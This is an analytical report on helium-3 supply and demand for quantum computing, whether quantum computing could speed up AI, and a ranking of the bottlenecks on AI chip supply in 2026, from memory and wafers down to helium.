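*Rare, Unique, Valuable*, a page by Pulsar Helium, which explores for helium in Minnesota, projects that quantum computing will need more than 50,000 litres of helium-3 a year. It attributes the figure to announcements by Bluefors and Interlune, an American company that plans to mine helium-3 on the Moon. By the formula above, 50,000 litres would fill about 1,200 large refrigerators, or 2,400 with 20 litres each. PostQuantum puts the number of refrigerators in use worldwide in the low thousands, so the forecast implies adding roughly that many every year. Demand could still reach that level if companies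 began building million-qubit computers at today's 25 qubits per litre.

Another forecast, that quantum computing will need 300 to 400 kilograms a year, is much harder to believe. A kilogram of helium-3 is about 7,400 litres, so 400 kilograms would fill about 75,000 large refrigerators a year. PostQuantum suspects that whoever made the estimate assumed quantum computers use up helium-3 as fuel, the way a fusion reactor would.

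*Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* repeats a forecast that the total helium-3 shortage will reach 55,000 litres a year. If output stayed at 40,000 litres, a shortage that large would mean total demand of 95,000 litres, well above the 2008 peak.

### What the Interlune contracts show

The Quantum Insider's *Bluefors Enters Deal to Secure Lunar Helium-3 Supply From Interlune* reports that Bluefors has agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres of lunar helium-3 a year from Interlune between 2028 and 2037. The annual maximum would fill 250 refrigerators that use 40 litres each, or 500 that use 20. Those numbers are much closer to the middle rows of the table than to the sellers' forecasts. PostQuantum values the deal at more than $300 million. If Interlune delivered the full 100,000 litres for $300 million, Bluefors would pay $3,000 a litre, slightly above today's bulk price.

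Because the contract's 10,000 litres a year is a maximum, it is better evidence that Bluefors worries about its supply than that it expects to use that much. Maybell Quantum, another Interlune customer, makes refrigerators designed to need less helium-3, so it could fill more machines with the same amount. If each machine held 10 litres, 1,000 litres a year would fill 100 of them.

The US Department of Energy has ordered three litres of helium-3 from Interlune for delivery by April 2029, according to David. That is too little to fill one ordinary dilution refrigerator.

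Helium-3 also seems easier to buy today than it was in 2009. Air Liquide's advertisement *Helium-3 He3* promises delivery anywhere in the world within two to four weeks. The promise may not apply to an order of thousands of litres, but a supplier that was turning away regular customers would be unlikely to make it.

### More helium-3 from tritium

Canada's heavy-water reactors produce tritium as an unwanted by-product, and the Darlington plant in Ontario removes and stores it. World Nuclear News' *Helium-3 to be extracted from Canadian tritium* describes how Laurentis Energy Partners prepared to collect helium-3 from this store. PostQuantum's *Helium-3 Alternatives* cites an estimate that about 100,000 litres of helium-3 had accumulated there by 2017, enough for 2,500 large refrigerators. Romania is building a similar plant and expects to begin trial operation in 2027.

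PostQuantum's own figures suggest that civilian tritium could add more helium-3 than its estimate of only a few thousand litres a year. It says that the Canadian and South Korean plants extract 2 to 3 kilograms of tritium a year. Each kilogram eventually becomes about 7,400 litres of helium-3. If the operators kept the tritium and collected all the gas, the yearly output would approach 15,000 to 22,000 litres after several decades.

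Governments could also make tritium on purpose by irradiating lithium in reactors, as the United States does for its nuclear weapons, but this is a slow way to get helium-3. After a decade, a programme that made 1 kilogram of tritium a year would yield only about 3,200 litres of helium-3 a year.

Fusion companies may want the tritium before it decays into helium-3. CNL estimates that a large fusion plant would use 50 to 60 kilograms a year, far more than the world's civilian production, so fusion plants would have to make most of their own. They would still need outside tritium to start up, and every kilogram they bought would reduce the future supply of helium-3 by 7,400 litres.

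### Helium-3 from ordinary helium and from the Moon

Helium from natural gas usually contains 0.05 to 0.3 parts per million of helium-3. Interlune says it has separated helium-3 of 99% purity from Grade-A helium, and that its method could triple the US supply, according to The Quantum Insider's *Interlune Develops Cryogenic Technology to Expand Helium-3 Supply for Quantum Computing* (2026). The equipment would attach to existing plants that liquefy helium, and the US Air Force is paying Interlune to develop it for production in industrial quantities.

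The amount of helium these plants process limits how much helium-3 they can recover. At 0.2 parts per million, the 81 million cubic metres of helium the United States sold in 2025 contained about 16,000 litres of helium-3. Recovering half of it would add 8,000 litres a year. If American supply is now about 4,000 litres a year, this would triple it. That is possible, but nearly all American helium would have to pass through the new equipment. Even perfect recovery from the whole world's helium would yield only about 38,000 litres a year.

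The economics of separation have improved. PostQuantum cites a 2020 analysis that found it marginal at $2,750 a litre and viable at $12,000, close to today's price for purified helium-3. Of the possible new sources, this one could probably start soonest. It would also tie some of the helium-3 supply to the natural gas industry for the first time, so an outage like Qatar's would reduce the supply of both helium-3 and ordinary helium.

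Supply from the Moon is much less certain. Lunar soil contains helium-3 from the solar wind, but only around ten parts per billion in many samples. Interlune's contract with Bluefors covers 10,000 litres a year, which weigh 1.3 kilograms, so Interlune would have to process at least 130,000 tonnes of soil a year and ship the gas to Earth. The company aims to demonstrate extraction in 2027 and open a pilot plant in 2029, a year after the contract's delivery period begins. PostQuantum expects no commercial volumes before the early 2030s.

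### Magnetic cooling

Magnetic refrigerators can reach similar temperatures without helium-3. A strong magnet lines up the magnetic atoms in a crystal, and the crystal gives off heat. The machine removes that heat, disconnects the crystal from its surroundings and slowly weakens the magnetic field. The atoms then fall out of line and absorb heat from whatever the crystal touches.

A single crystal has to stop and recharge, so continuous machines use several in turn. The German company kiutra has demonstrated one that stays below 30 mK and has enough wiring for a five-qubit processor. It removes just over 3 microwatts at 50 mK, according to PostQuantum, whereas an ideal dilution refrigerator with a flow of 1 millimole per second would remove 210 microwatts.

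kiutra has announced a much stronger model with 20 microwatts of cooling at 20 mK, about two-thirds of what a large Bluefors machine provides, and expects customers to have it in 2027. If it performs as specified, it could replace many dilution refrigerators in laboratories and some in mid-sized quantum computers. Its magnets are a complication, because stray fields disturb superconducting qubits. The crystals also often contain rare earths such as gadolinium, which China has controlled since April 2025.

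Researchers are also trying to build electronic coolers onto the chips. *Demonstration of a scalable all-solid-state refrigerator exploiting diffusion geometries* (2026) cites an experiment that cooled a piece of silicon 1 millimetre wide from 244 to 161 mK, which is still far too warm for superconducting qubits. Savitsky (2026), in *As helium-3 runs scarce, researchers seek new ways to chill quantum computers*, suggests that future machines may combine several cooling methods, which could reduce the amount of helium-3 needed by using it only for the coldest stage.

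### Do larger shared refrigerators save helium-3?

Putting several dilution units in one large refrigerator doesn't by itself save helium-3. Ten units with 20 litres each need 200 litres whether they are in one machine or ten. Sharing a large refrigerator still reduces demand if it replaces small ones that are idle much of the time.

The larger saving is in electricity. A pulse tube needs about 1,500 watts of power for each watt of cooling at its coldest stage, while a central plant like those at particle accelerators needs about 220 watts, according to Croot and colleagues. Such a plant would hold much more helium-4 than a set of pulse tubes, but the dilution units would still need the same amount of helium-3.

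### Warmer qubits and other kinds of quantum computer

Some qubits can work at 1 K, where helium-4 alone provides enough cooling. Bluefors sells a helium-4 refrigerator that removes at least 200 milliwatts of heat at about 1 K, more than 6,000 times what its large dilution refrigerator can remove at 20 mK.

Silicon spin qubits, which store information in the magnetism of single electrons, are the main candidates for running at warmer temperatures. PostQuantum reports that in 2024 researchers ran them above 1 K and got 98.92% of two-qubit operations right. Error correction starts to become practical above about 99.5%, so researchers would need to cut the error rate by more than half. Standard superconducting qubits can't run this warm, because at 1 K heat alone would put 44% of them in the wrong state.

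*A continuously-cooled 3He/4He phase separation refrigerator* (2025) describes a prototype for applications that need temperatures between these extremes. It uses just two litres of helium-3 but cools only to 585 mK, so it can't cool superconducting qubits either.

Trapped-ion and neutral-atom computers don't need dilution refrigerators. Photonic computers, which calculate with particles of light, usually need their light detectors cooled to between 1 and 4 K, which takes only helium-4. A long helium-3 shortage would therefore hold back companies whose computers need dilution refrigerators and give their rivals an advantage.

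### What did the 2026 helium-4 shortage do to quantum laboratories?

Most modern dilution refrigerators need little new helium-4, because both the pulse tube and the dilution unit circulate their gas in closed loops. A laboratory needs more mainly to fill a new machine or replace gas that has leaked.

Older "wet" refrigerators are much more exposed, because they cool themselves with liquid helium-4 that boils away. Removing 1 watt of heat at 4.2 K takes about 33 litres of liquid a day. Physics Today reported in April 2026 that the gas company Messer had raised the price by about 14%, to $31.70 a litre. At that price, 33 litres a day would cost more than $1,000. A laboratory can avoid most of this cost by capturing the gas and liquefying it again.

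Researchers also get lower priority than hospitals and chipmakers when suppliers ration helium. The chemist Sophia Hayes told Physics Today that suppliers had cut some allotments in half. In Japan, some facilities without equipment to reliquefy their helium had to shut down instruments. The laboratories in the article mostly use helium to cool magnets for chemical and medical studies, and none reported that a quantum computer had stopped.

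Quantum chipmakers may have been more exposed to helium shortages when they tested their chips. *Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* describes a testing machine that can cool a whole wafer to 4 K in ten minutes, but it draws liquid helium-4 from two storage tanks and lets it boil away. Adding a cooler to reliquefy the gas would remove most of that exposure.

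## Would a delay to quantum computers delay AI?

A delay to quantum computers probably wouldn't delay AI before the 2030s. The leading AI companies train and run their models on ordinary chips, and most proposals for speeding up AI with quantum computers fail once someone counts all the computing resources they need. Simulating molecules is the best exception, but it would help only some kinds of AI.

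### What today's leading models run on

No developer of a leading model appears to have published a training run that used a quantum computer, and none of the following accounts mentions one. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips (Anthropic, 2026). Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists TPUs as the training hardware, and Google DeepMind (2026) also lists them for a robotics model released in July.

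*Quantum Computing Rescues an AI at Its Memory Limit* (Parker, 2026) describes the nearest case, a much smaller one in which the company Multiverse Computing improved Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by adding a module that runs on real quantum hardware. The module has about 6,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, while Llama has 8 billion. Engineers could add 6,000 ordinary parameters with almost no extra computing, so the useful test is whether the quantum parameters improve the model more than the same number of ordinary ones would.

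### The proposed speed-ups

Most proposals for using quantum computers in AI rely on algorithms that need fewer steps than ordinary ones. A quadratic speed-up cuts a job of a trillion steps to a million, and an exponential speed-up might cut it to a few dozen.

| Proposed use | Speed-up in theory | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying N × N matrices | From about N³ steps to N² | Slow operations, loading data |
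| Solving linear equations, including some training methods | Exponential | Loading data, reading out the answer |
| Grouping similar training data | Exponential | Loading data, which must also form clear groups |
| Search and optimisation | Quadratic | Slow operations, competition from parallel chips |
| Quantum neural networks | None proved in general | Hard to train, sensitive to noise |
| Simulating molecules | Exponential for some problems | Error correction, narrow use |

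*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) surveyed quantum algorithms for deep learning and concluded that hardware progress alone would not let quantum computers meaningfully affect the field in the next decade or two.

### Why quantum operations are slow

Qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer running a long calculation has to spread each "logical" qubit over many physical ones and check them repeatedly. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one basic logic operation on a superconducting machine takes about 165 rounds of checks, at 1 microsecond each. An ordinary chip performs an equivalent operation in under a nanosecond.

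Error correction also greatly increases the number of physical qubits a machine needs. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, consider a future computer with 10,000 logical qubits. At about 1,900 physical qubits for each logical one, it would need about 19 million physical qubits. At today's ratio of 25 qubits per litre of helium-3, cooling them would take 19 years of the world's helium-3 output.

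Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for the same money, quantum computers are at a disadvantage to GPUs by a factor of about 10 trillion. This is the product of three factors: quantum gates are a thousand times slower, error correction adds a hundredfold overhead, and GPUs can run a hundred million times more operations in parallel. Quantum algorithms speed up the multiplication of N-by-N matrices by a factor of at most about N, so the matrices would need more than 10 trillion rows to make up for this. Those in Llama 3 405B, a large model from 2024, are about 16,000 wide.

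### Getting data in and answers out

An exponential speed-up could overcome even that handicap. The best-known candidate is the HHL algorithm, which solves systems of linear equations. It can store a billion numbers in the combined state of 30 qubits, but someone first has to load those numbers, and a measurement reveals only a little of the state before destroying it.

Many proposals assume that quantum random access memory (QRAM) will solve the loading problem by supplying many stored values at once. Gundlach and colleagues warn that reliable QRAM may be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or impossible. Without QRAM or something like it, an exponential speed-up can shrink to a polynomial one, according to the review *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026).

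Language models train on around 10 trillion tokens. If each token takes 16 bits, the future quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues describe could load them in about 44 hours, at 1 gigabit a second. A single GPU could read them in 16 seconds. On the quantum computer, an algorithm that had to reload the data for each of 1,000 runs would take five years for the loading alone.

*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates the full runtime of a training method that Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024. The method turns many training steps into one huge set of linear equations and solves them with a quantum algorithm. The table shows where the quantum method breaks even, assuming only 100 of the model's parameters matter in the answer.

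| What the comparison includes | Parameters at break-even | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | About 1,000 | About 30 years |
| Solving, loading and reading out | About 1 million | About 300 billion years |
| The whole process, against ordinary training | About 10²¹ | Over 3 trillion years |

Reading out takes so much computation because finding 100 values to within 1% requires about 10 billion runs. If a tenth of all parameters matter, the full quantum method never catches up with ordinary computers. Once every 100 training steps, it also needs an ordinary computer to calculate how the model should change, so it could reduce the computation by at most a factor of about 100, however large the model.

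These figures depend on some odd assumptions, but the method remains impractical when they are changed. Wolf and colleagues assume an ordinary processor about 200,000 times slower than a 2020 GPU and quantum operations that take only 10 nanoseconds, both of which favour the quantum computer. But they also use an inefficient quantum solver, because nobody has published a detailed estimate of the hardware needed for the better one. By the usual scaling formulas, the better solver might cut the time by a factor of several hundred thousand, which would still leave millions of years.

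Better ordinary algorithms can also shrink or remove a quantum computer's advantage. A quantum method for recommending products once seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary one, until the computer scientist Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm that removed the exponential gap. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, describes how a quantum processor simulated a model of magnetism better than brute-force methods could, and how researchers later reproduced the results on ordinary computers by using more of the problem's structure.

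### When does a quadratic speed-up pay off?

Grover's algorithm searches an unsorted list of N items in about √N steps. AI developers could in principle use it to find the best settings for a training run or the best action for an AI agent. Whether this saves time depends on the size of the search.

Suppose a quantum computer takes 10 microseconds per step and an ordinary chip does 10¹⁴ steps a second, roughly the speed of a 2020 GPU in low-precision arithmetic. If the quantum computer needs X steps to solve a problem, the chip needs X².

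- The quantum computer takes X × 10⁻⁵ seconds.
- The chip takes X² × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.
- The two are equal when X is 10⁹, so the chip does 10¹⁸ steps. Both take 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

A real search has to evaluate each candidate. If that takes 1,000 operations, each search step takes 1,000 times longer on both machines. They still break even at X = 10⁹, but both now take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The quantum computer is faster only for longer searches.

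The example so far uses only one ordinary chip. Searches are easy to divide among many chips, and using P ordinary chips multiplies the break-even time by about P, according to Babbush and colleagues' formula.

| Ordinary chips | Break-even with 1 operation per step | Break-even with 1,000 operations per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 116 days | 317 years |
| 100,000 | 32 years | 32,000 years |

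Adding quantum computers helps much less, because 100 of them finish a Grover search only 10 times as fast as one.

AI developers do not run searches this large. The largest search for training settings that Gundlach and colleagues know of tried several hundred combinations, whereas by their model, Grover's algorithm gives an advantage only above about 10²⁴. The algorithm also fails easily when the result of each trial is partly random, as it often is in training.

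Larger speed-ups would change this. Hoefler and colleagues calculate how many 16-bit multiplications each search step can include if a quantum computer is to outperform a classical one within two weeks. A quadratic speed-up doesn't leave time for even one, while a cubic speed-up allows about 46,000 and a quartic one 2.8 million. A better algorithm could therefore help AI far more than moderately faster qubits.

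### Quantum neural networks

Researchers can train a quantum circuit directly instead of speeding up ordinary AI. They adjust the circuit's settings much as they would adjust a neural network's parameters. A circuit with n qubits works with 2ⁿ values at once, so it might learn patterns that an ordinary network of similar size can't.

Training a quantum circuit often fails because of "barren plateaus", where changing any setting makes almost no measurable difference to the result. If the typical difference halves with every two qubits added, it is about 3 parts in 100 million at 50 qubits, and detecting it above the randomness of measurement takes about 10¹⁵ runs. At 10,000 runs a second, one adjustment would take more than 3,500 years. Some circuit designs avoid this problem, but hardware noise can also create barren plateaus.

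Full error correction would remove most of the noise, but *Quantum Error Correction and Detection for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) calls it infeasible in the near term. *Almost fault-tolerant quantum machine learning with drastic overhead reduction* (2025) proposes correcting only the operations that take fewer resources to protect. In its tests, models remained trainable with about 0.2% noise in the uncorrected operations. This makes quantum machine learning easier to try, but it doesn't show that the resulting models beat ordinary ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite careful benchmarks that found little or no advantage.

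### Simulated chemistry as training data

Molecules follow quantum mechanics, so a quantum computer can simulate them more directly than an ordinary chip can. The input is also small, because a list of atoms and their positions is enough to describe a molecule. For these reasons, Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising application of quantum computers. An AI developer could use a quantum computer to calculate the properties of many molecules and train a model on the results.

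Even here, quantum computers don't speed up every problem. According to *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025), finding a system's lowest-energy state is probably hard for them too, though they can efficiently find states that are stable against small changes.

Producing enough data would also be slow. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) gives an estimate of 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations for useful chemistry. If each operation takes 10 microseconds and they run one after another, one simulation would take between 2.8 hours and 116 days. A training set of 100,000 molecules would then take one machine about 32 years at the fastest. A few very accurate results could still be valuable for checking simulations that need less computation.

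Such data would improve AI models of molecules and materials. It would do little to help AI write software or run AI experiments, the abilities that the shortest AI timelines depend on.

### The strongest case for quantum computing

The people who expect the most from quantum computing already have machines to experiment with. In CBINEWS's *量子计算借力AI加速落地，已经有公司开始用了* (July 2026), Nobushige Oguri of SoftBank, which had 21 pilot projects under way, described quantum computers as a new kind of accelerator that will strengthen current AI. Lara Jehi of the Cleveland Clinic said that the largest simulations had grown from 10 atoms in autumn 2024 to a 12,635-atom protein complex, and that a million atoms might be one or two years away.

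Jehi's atom counts probably overstate what the quantum processors do by themselves. The method she describes uses AI and ordinary computers to find the most important fragments of a molecule, and the quantum computer simulates only those. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (March 2026) argued that quantum computers had beaten ordinary ones, but not yet on any problem that matters outside the demonstration.

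The clearest way quantum computing could advance AI is by leading to better chips. Mitsubishi Chemical wants to use it to simulate metal oxides for the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking. Qi Gao, a scientist at the company, expects the algorithms to take another two years and thinks 2028 and 2029 will be very important years for quantum computing.

Even if Gao is right, those dates fall after 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match the best human AI researchers. Fabs would then need time to test any new coating, so it would be unlikely to improve many AI chips before about 2030. The benefit might also be modest. Total AI computing power grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so if the coating made chips 5% better, the gain would equal about 19 days of growth. A two-year delay to quantum computers would then put AI computing power about 19 days behind for those two years.

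Quantum computing could matter more if AI progress turns out slower than these forecasts. Gundlach and colleagues point out that GPU progress may stall in the 2030s, and that working error-corrected quantum computers would let researchers discover algorithms by trial and error. Much of modern AI was discovered this way, so the quantum algorithms known today may be a poor guide to what researchers would find. At least one AI company, Anthropic, has planned around ordinary chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says Anthropic has committed to running its models on Amazon's Trainium chips for the next decade.

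A shortage of helium-3 would delay only some of this work. SoftBank's customers use machines from both IBM and Quantinuum, and Quantinuum's trapped-ion computers do not need dilution refrigerators.

### AI is already helping quantum computing

For now, AI helps quantum computing more than quantum computing helps AI. The quantum company IonQ and Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained a generative AI model to write quantum circuits for optimisation problems. Voss (2026), in *IonQ and ORNL Cut Quantum Optimization Time to 28 Seconds*, reports that the model takes about 28 seconds whatever the size of the problem. The usual method took 34 seconds for 4 qubits and more than 11 minutes for 12. Ordinary computers can easily simulate circuits that small, so the test shows faster preparation, not a quantum advantage.

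AI also helps with theory. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, November 2026) reported a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The proof establishes that a quantum computer can solve a problem with exponentially fewer reads of its input only if the problem has some special structure. An exponential speed-up in AI therefore depends on finding such structure in the task.

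Quantum computers also depend on ordinary chips. Babbush and colleagues expect error correction to use thousands of processor cores to work out which errors have occurred. A severe chip shortage could therefore delay quantum computers, although they would need very few chips compared with the 100,000 GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra.

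## What limits the supply of AI chips, and would they be the first to run short?

In late 2026, memory chips limit the supply of AI accelerators the most, followed closely by TSMC's most advanced wafers. Helium and rare earths rank last, because no chipmaker has reported making fewer AI chips for lack of either. If either ran short, chipmakers would probably cut accelerators last, since accelerator buyers can pay the most. The main exception is a shortage at a fab that makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because phone-chip fabs cannot make HBM instead.

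### A ranking of the limits

| Rank | Limit | Effect in late 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory, especially HBM | Restricts accelerator output | Makers expect shortages until 2028 or 2030 |
| 2 | Leading-edge wafers | Restrict accelerator output | TSMC expects 2027 to be tighter |
| 3 | Advanced packaging | Restricts output, less than before | Gap is narrowing |
| 4 | Electric power | Delays some data centres | Gas turbines nearly sold out through 2029 |
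| 5 | EUV machines | Tight supply for new fabs | Could become the main limit in 2028–2030 |
| 6 | Finance | Chip orders still exceed supply | Could change quickly |
| 7 | Yttrium | Coating firms short, no known loss of chips | Main new supply due in 2028 |
| 8 | Helium-4 | Higher prices, no known loss of AI chips | Depends on the Strait of Hormuz |

The ranking is a judgement, and the top two limits could easily swap places. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI reports that the tightest limit moved from packaging in late 2024 to HBM in 2025, and expects advanced wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

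### The memory shortage

The clearest evidence of a memory shortage is that prices have risen far more than shipments. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that revenue from DRAM, the chips that serve as computers' working memory and are stacked to make HBM, rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. With more capacity, makers would have shipped far more at that price.

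SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its third-quarter revenue, based on figures in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The company has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements. Samsung expects the shortage to last until 2028, according to *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* (Amir, 2026). Both companies gain if customers believe such forecasts, because worried customers sign long contracts. But some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines, according to Epoch AI, and that is harder to dismiss.

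Helium did not start this shortage. According to Rojas (2026), the price of a basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row. The run therefore began in April 2025, eleven months before Qatar's helium plants stopped. BlackRock fund managers quoted by Axios attribute the rise in chip prices to rapidly growing demand rather than supply.

### Wafers and packaging

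Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two most advanced processes, 3 nm and 2 nm, were both in short supply in September. *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026), an overview by the investment firm Apollo, cites an estimate that the 3 nm lines will be almost fully used through at least 2027.

Wafer prices reflect the shortage less than memory prices do, because TSMC holds them down. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase. Wei also said that customers' combined forecasts overstate demand, so TSMC makes its own, lower estimate. Even after TSMC allows for customers' finances and electricity, that estimate exceeds supply, and the company expects the shortage to worsen in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC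 "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

Packaging, the step in which TSMC's CoWoS process joins a processor to its HBM stacks, is harder to rank among the limits on supply. Wei said in July that packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. The same month, techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* described the bottleneck as loosening and cited TrendForce's projection that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. Both can be right, since a 10% gap still leaves customers without chips. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put the wait for packaging equipment at up to eight months. New fabs take years, so packaging should be able to catch up sooner than wafers.

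### Power, EUV machines and finance

If electricity were the tightest limit, accelerators would pile up in warehouses and their buyers would stop bidding for memory. There was little sign of this by the autumn. TSMC sent staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and Wei said the results were good, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the October earnings call. The time the cloud company CoreWeave needed to install new hardware had fallen from about three months to weeks by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

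Power could still become a more pressing limit. Apollo reports that two big turbine makers are nearly sold out through 2029 and that buyers wait years for transformers. Investors' worries about slow data-centre construction had already helped to halve SK Hynix's share price from its mid-year peak.

EUV machines matter for chips that fabs will make several years from now. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of personal notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year. Each gigawatt of AI chips takes 3.5 machines, so the roughly 700 that should exist by 2030 could support at most 200 gigawatts, and less once some are used for phone chips. Patel expects these machines to become the main limit between 2028 and 2030. The notes are a weak source for such precise numbers, but TSMC's remarks also suggest that equipment is getting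 scarcer. In July the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October it called equipment supply tight. A magnet shortage would limit the supply of EUV machines further.

Finance could change within a quarter, unlike the supply of EUV machines. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy, and takes most of the operating profit of the cloud companies that lead it. If lenders or shareholders lost patience, orders would fall and every physical shortage in the table would ease. A helium shortage would then harm AI less, because fabs would have spare capacity.

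### Why helium ranks last

TSMC's results for 2026 show no sign of the helium outage. In April, in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company said it expected no near-term effect on operations, although more expensive gases and chemicals might reduce profits.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | 66.2% |
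| Second | $40.2 billion | 67.7% |
| Third | $46.7 billion | 66.4% |

TSMC's third-quarter revenue beat the top of its forecast, and the company attributed the dip in its margin mainly to starting up its 2 nm lines. Revenue can rise without an increase in output, but TSMC also reported higher wafer shipments. These results extend the evidence of undisturbed production to the end of September, although the company may still have been drawing on its stocks.

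### When a cheap input stops production

A low price does not make an input unimportant. Suppose each accelerator needs one processor, eight stacks of HBM and one place on a packaging line. In some month the industry has 120,000 processors, 800,000 stacks and room to package 110,000 accelerators. Output is the smallest of three numbers:

- processors: 120,000 ÷ 1 = 120,000 accelerators
- memory: 800,000 ÷ 8 = 100,000 accelerators
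- packaging: 110,000 ÷ 1 = 110,000 accelerators

The industry makes 100,000 accelerators and has 20,000 processors left over. Another 8,000 stacks would let it make 1,000 more accelerators, but extra processors would only add to the surplus. Economists call this production with fixed proportions.

A helium shortage can also limit chip output. If a fab plans to make 100,000 wafers but has enough helium for only 90,000, it loses 10,000 wafers that would have sold for $150 million, at $15,000 each. The missing helium would normally have cost about $100,000, based on a rough estimate of $10 per wafer.

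But a fab seldom reaches that point, because it can outbid other helium buyers. On the same numbers, with a gross margin of 66%, a wafer earns about $9,900 more than it costs to make, so the fab would do better to pay nearly 1,000 times the normal price for helium than to leave the wafer unmade. If a wafer takes $50 of helium, the fab could still pay about 200 times the normal price. Welders and balloon sellers would stop buying long before that, which would free their helium for the fab.

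A buyer can easily pay more for a material that is a small part of its costs, but this only helps while somebody has the material and is free to sell it. A high bid for yttrium does not secure a Chinese export licence. Bidding could also fail to secure helium for a few weeks if the only spare gas were on another continent with no containers to carry it. Bidding more also helps little when other buyers need the material just as badly.

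The last condition explains much of the ranking. The table shows how far AI chip designers could expand if they took an input away from everyone else. The first three rows use Epoch AI's estimates for the four largest designers, and the last row uses the whole chip industry's share of helium, in the range of 10% to 25%.

| Input | Share they already use | Most they could expand by taking the rest |
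|---|---|---|
| HBM | Over 90% | About 1.1 times |
| CoWoS packaging | 80–85% in late 2025 | About 1.2 times |
| Advanced logic wafers | About 12% | About 8 times |
| Helium-4 (all chipmakers) | 10–25% | 4 to 10 times |

Nvidia can outbid a phone company for wafers, but for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it mostly has to outbid Google and AMD, which also need it for AI accelerators, so the total number of accelerators stays about the same.

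The amount of each input that goes into a chip can also change over time. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its older H200. A designer that could not get enough memory could put less in each chip and accept slower performance on some tasks. Fabs can learn to use less helium, but neither change happens within days.

### Which chips would a fab cut first?

An accelerator maker can afford to pay much more for a wafer than a phone processor maker can. Suppose a wafer yields 40 good accelerator processors, and each finished accelerator sells for $34,000, the H100's price in 2022. The same wafer could instead yield 500 phone processors that sell for $100 each.

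| | Accelerators | Phone processors |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per wafer | $1.36 million | $50,000 |
| Extra cost per chip if the wafer price rises by $15,000 | $375 | $30 |
| Extra cost as a share of the chip's price | 1.1% | 30% |

The accelerator also needs memory and packaging, which together cost more than its processor, but these costs are far too small to close the gap. If TSMC auctioned its wafers, AI companies would win nearly all of them. Instead, TSMC negotiates prices and collects roughly the same amount for either wafer, so its own profit gives it a weaker reason to favour AI than the table suggests.

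In a helium shortage, a chipmaker with several fabs would do best to cut the products that earn the least profit per cubic metre of helium first. An advanced wafer that sells for $15,000 and takes 0.4 cubic metres earns $37,500 of revenue per cubic metre. If an older type of wafer sells for $2,000 and takes 0.1 cubic metres, it earns $20,000 per cubic metre, and the chipmaker should cut it first. But if it takes only 0.04, it earns $50,000, and on revenue alone the advanced wafer should go first. Nobody has published good figures for helium use by type of wafer, so the usual assumption that cheap chips would go first is plausible but unproven. Weak demand for older chips supports that assumption. TSMC said in July that customers were not ordering much from its older processes, apart from power-management chips and image sensors, so cutting the other older wafers would cost it little.

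### Did memory makers behave as predicted in 2026?

Broadly, the memory shortage has hurt makers of cheap devices rather than AI companies. Rojas reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron directed supply towards AI memory and stopped treating PCs as their priority. Between November 2025 and August 2026, the market research firm IDC cut its forecast for 2026 smartphone shipments from a fall of 0.9% to a fall of 16.7%, according to *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a digest written by Claude. IDC expects phones under $100 to become permanently unprofitable. Memory is a large part of the cost of such a phone, so its maker cannot absorb a more than fourfold rise in the price of memory.

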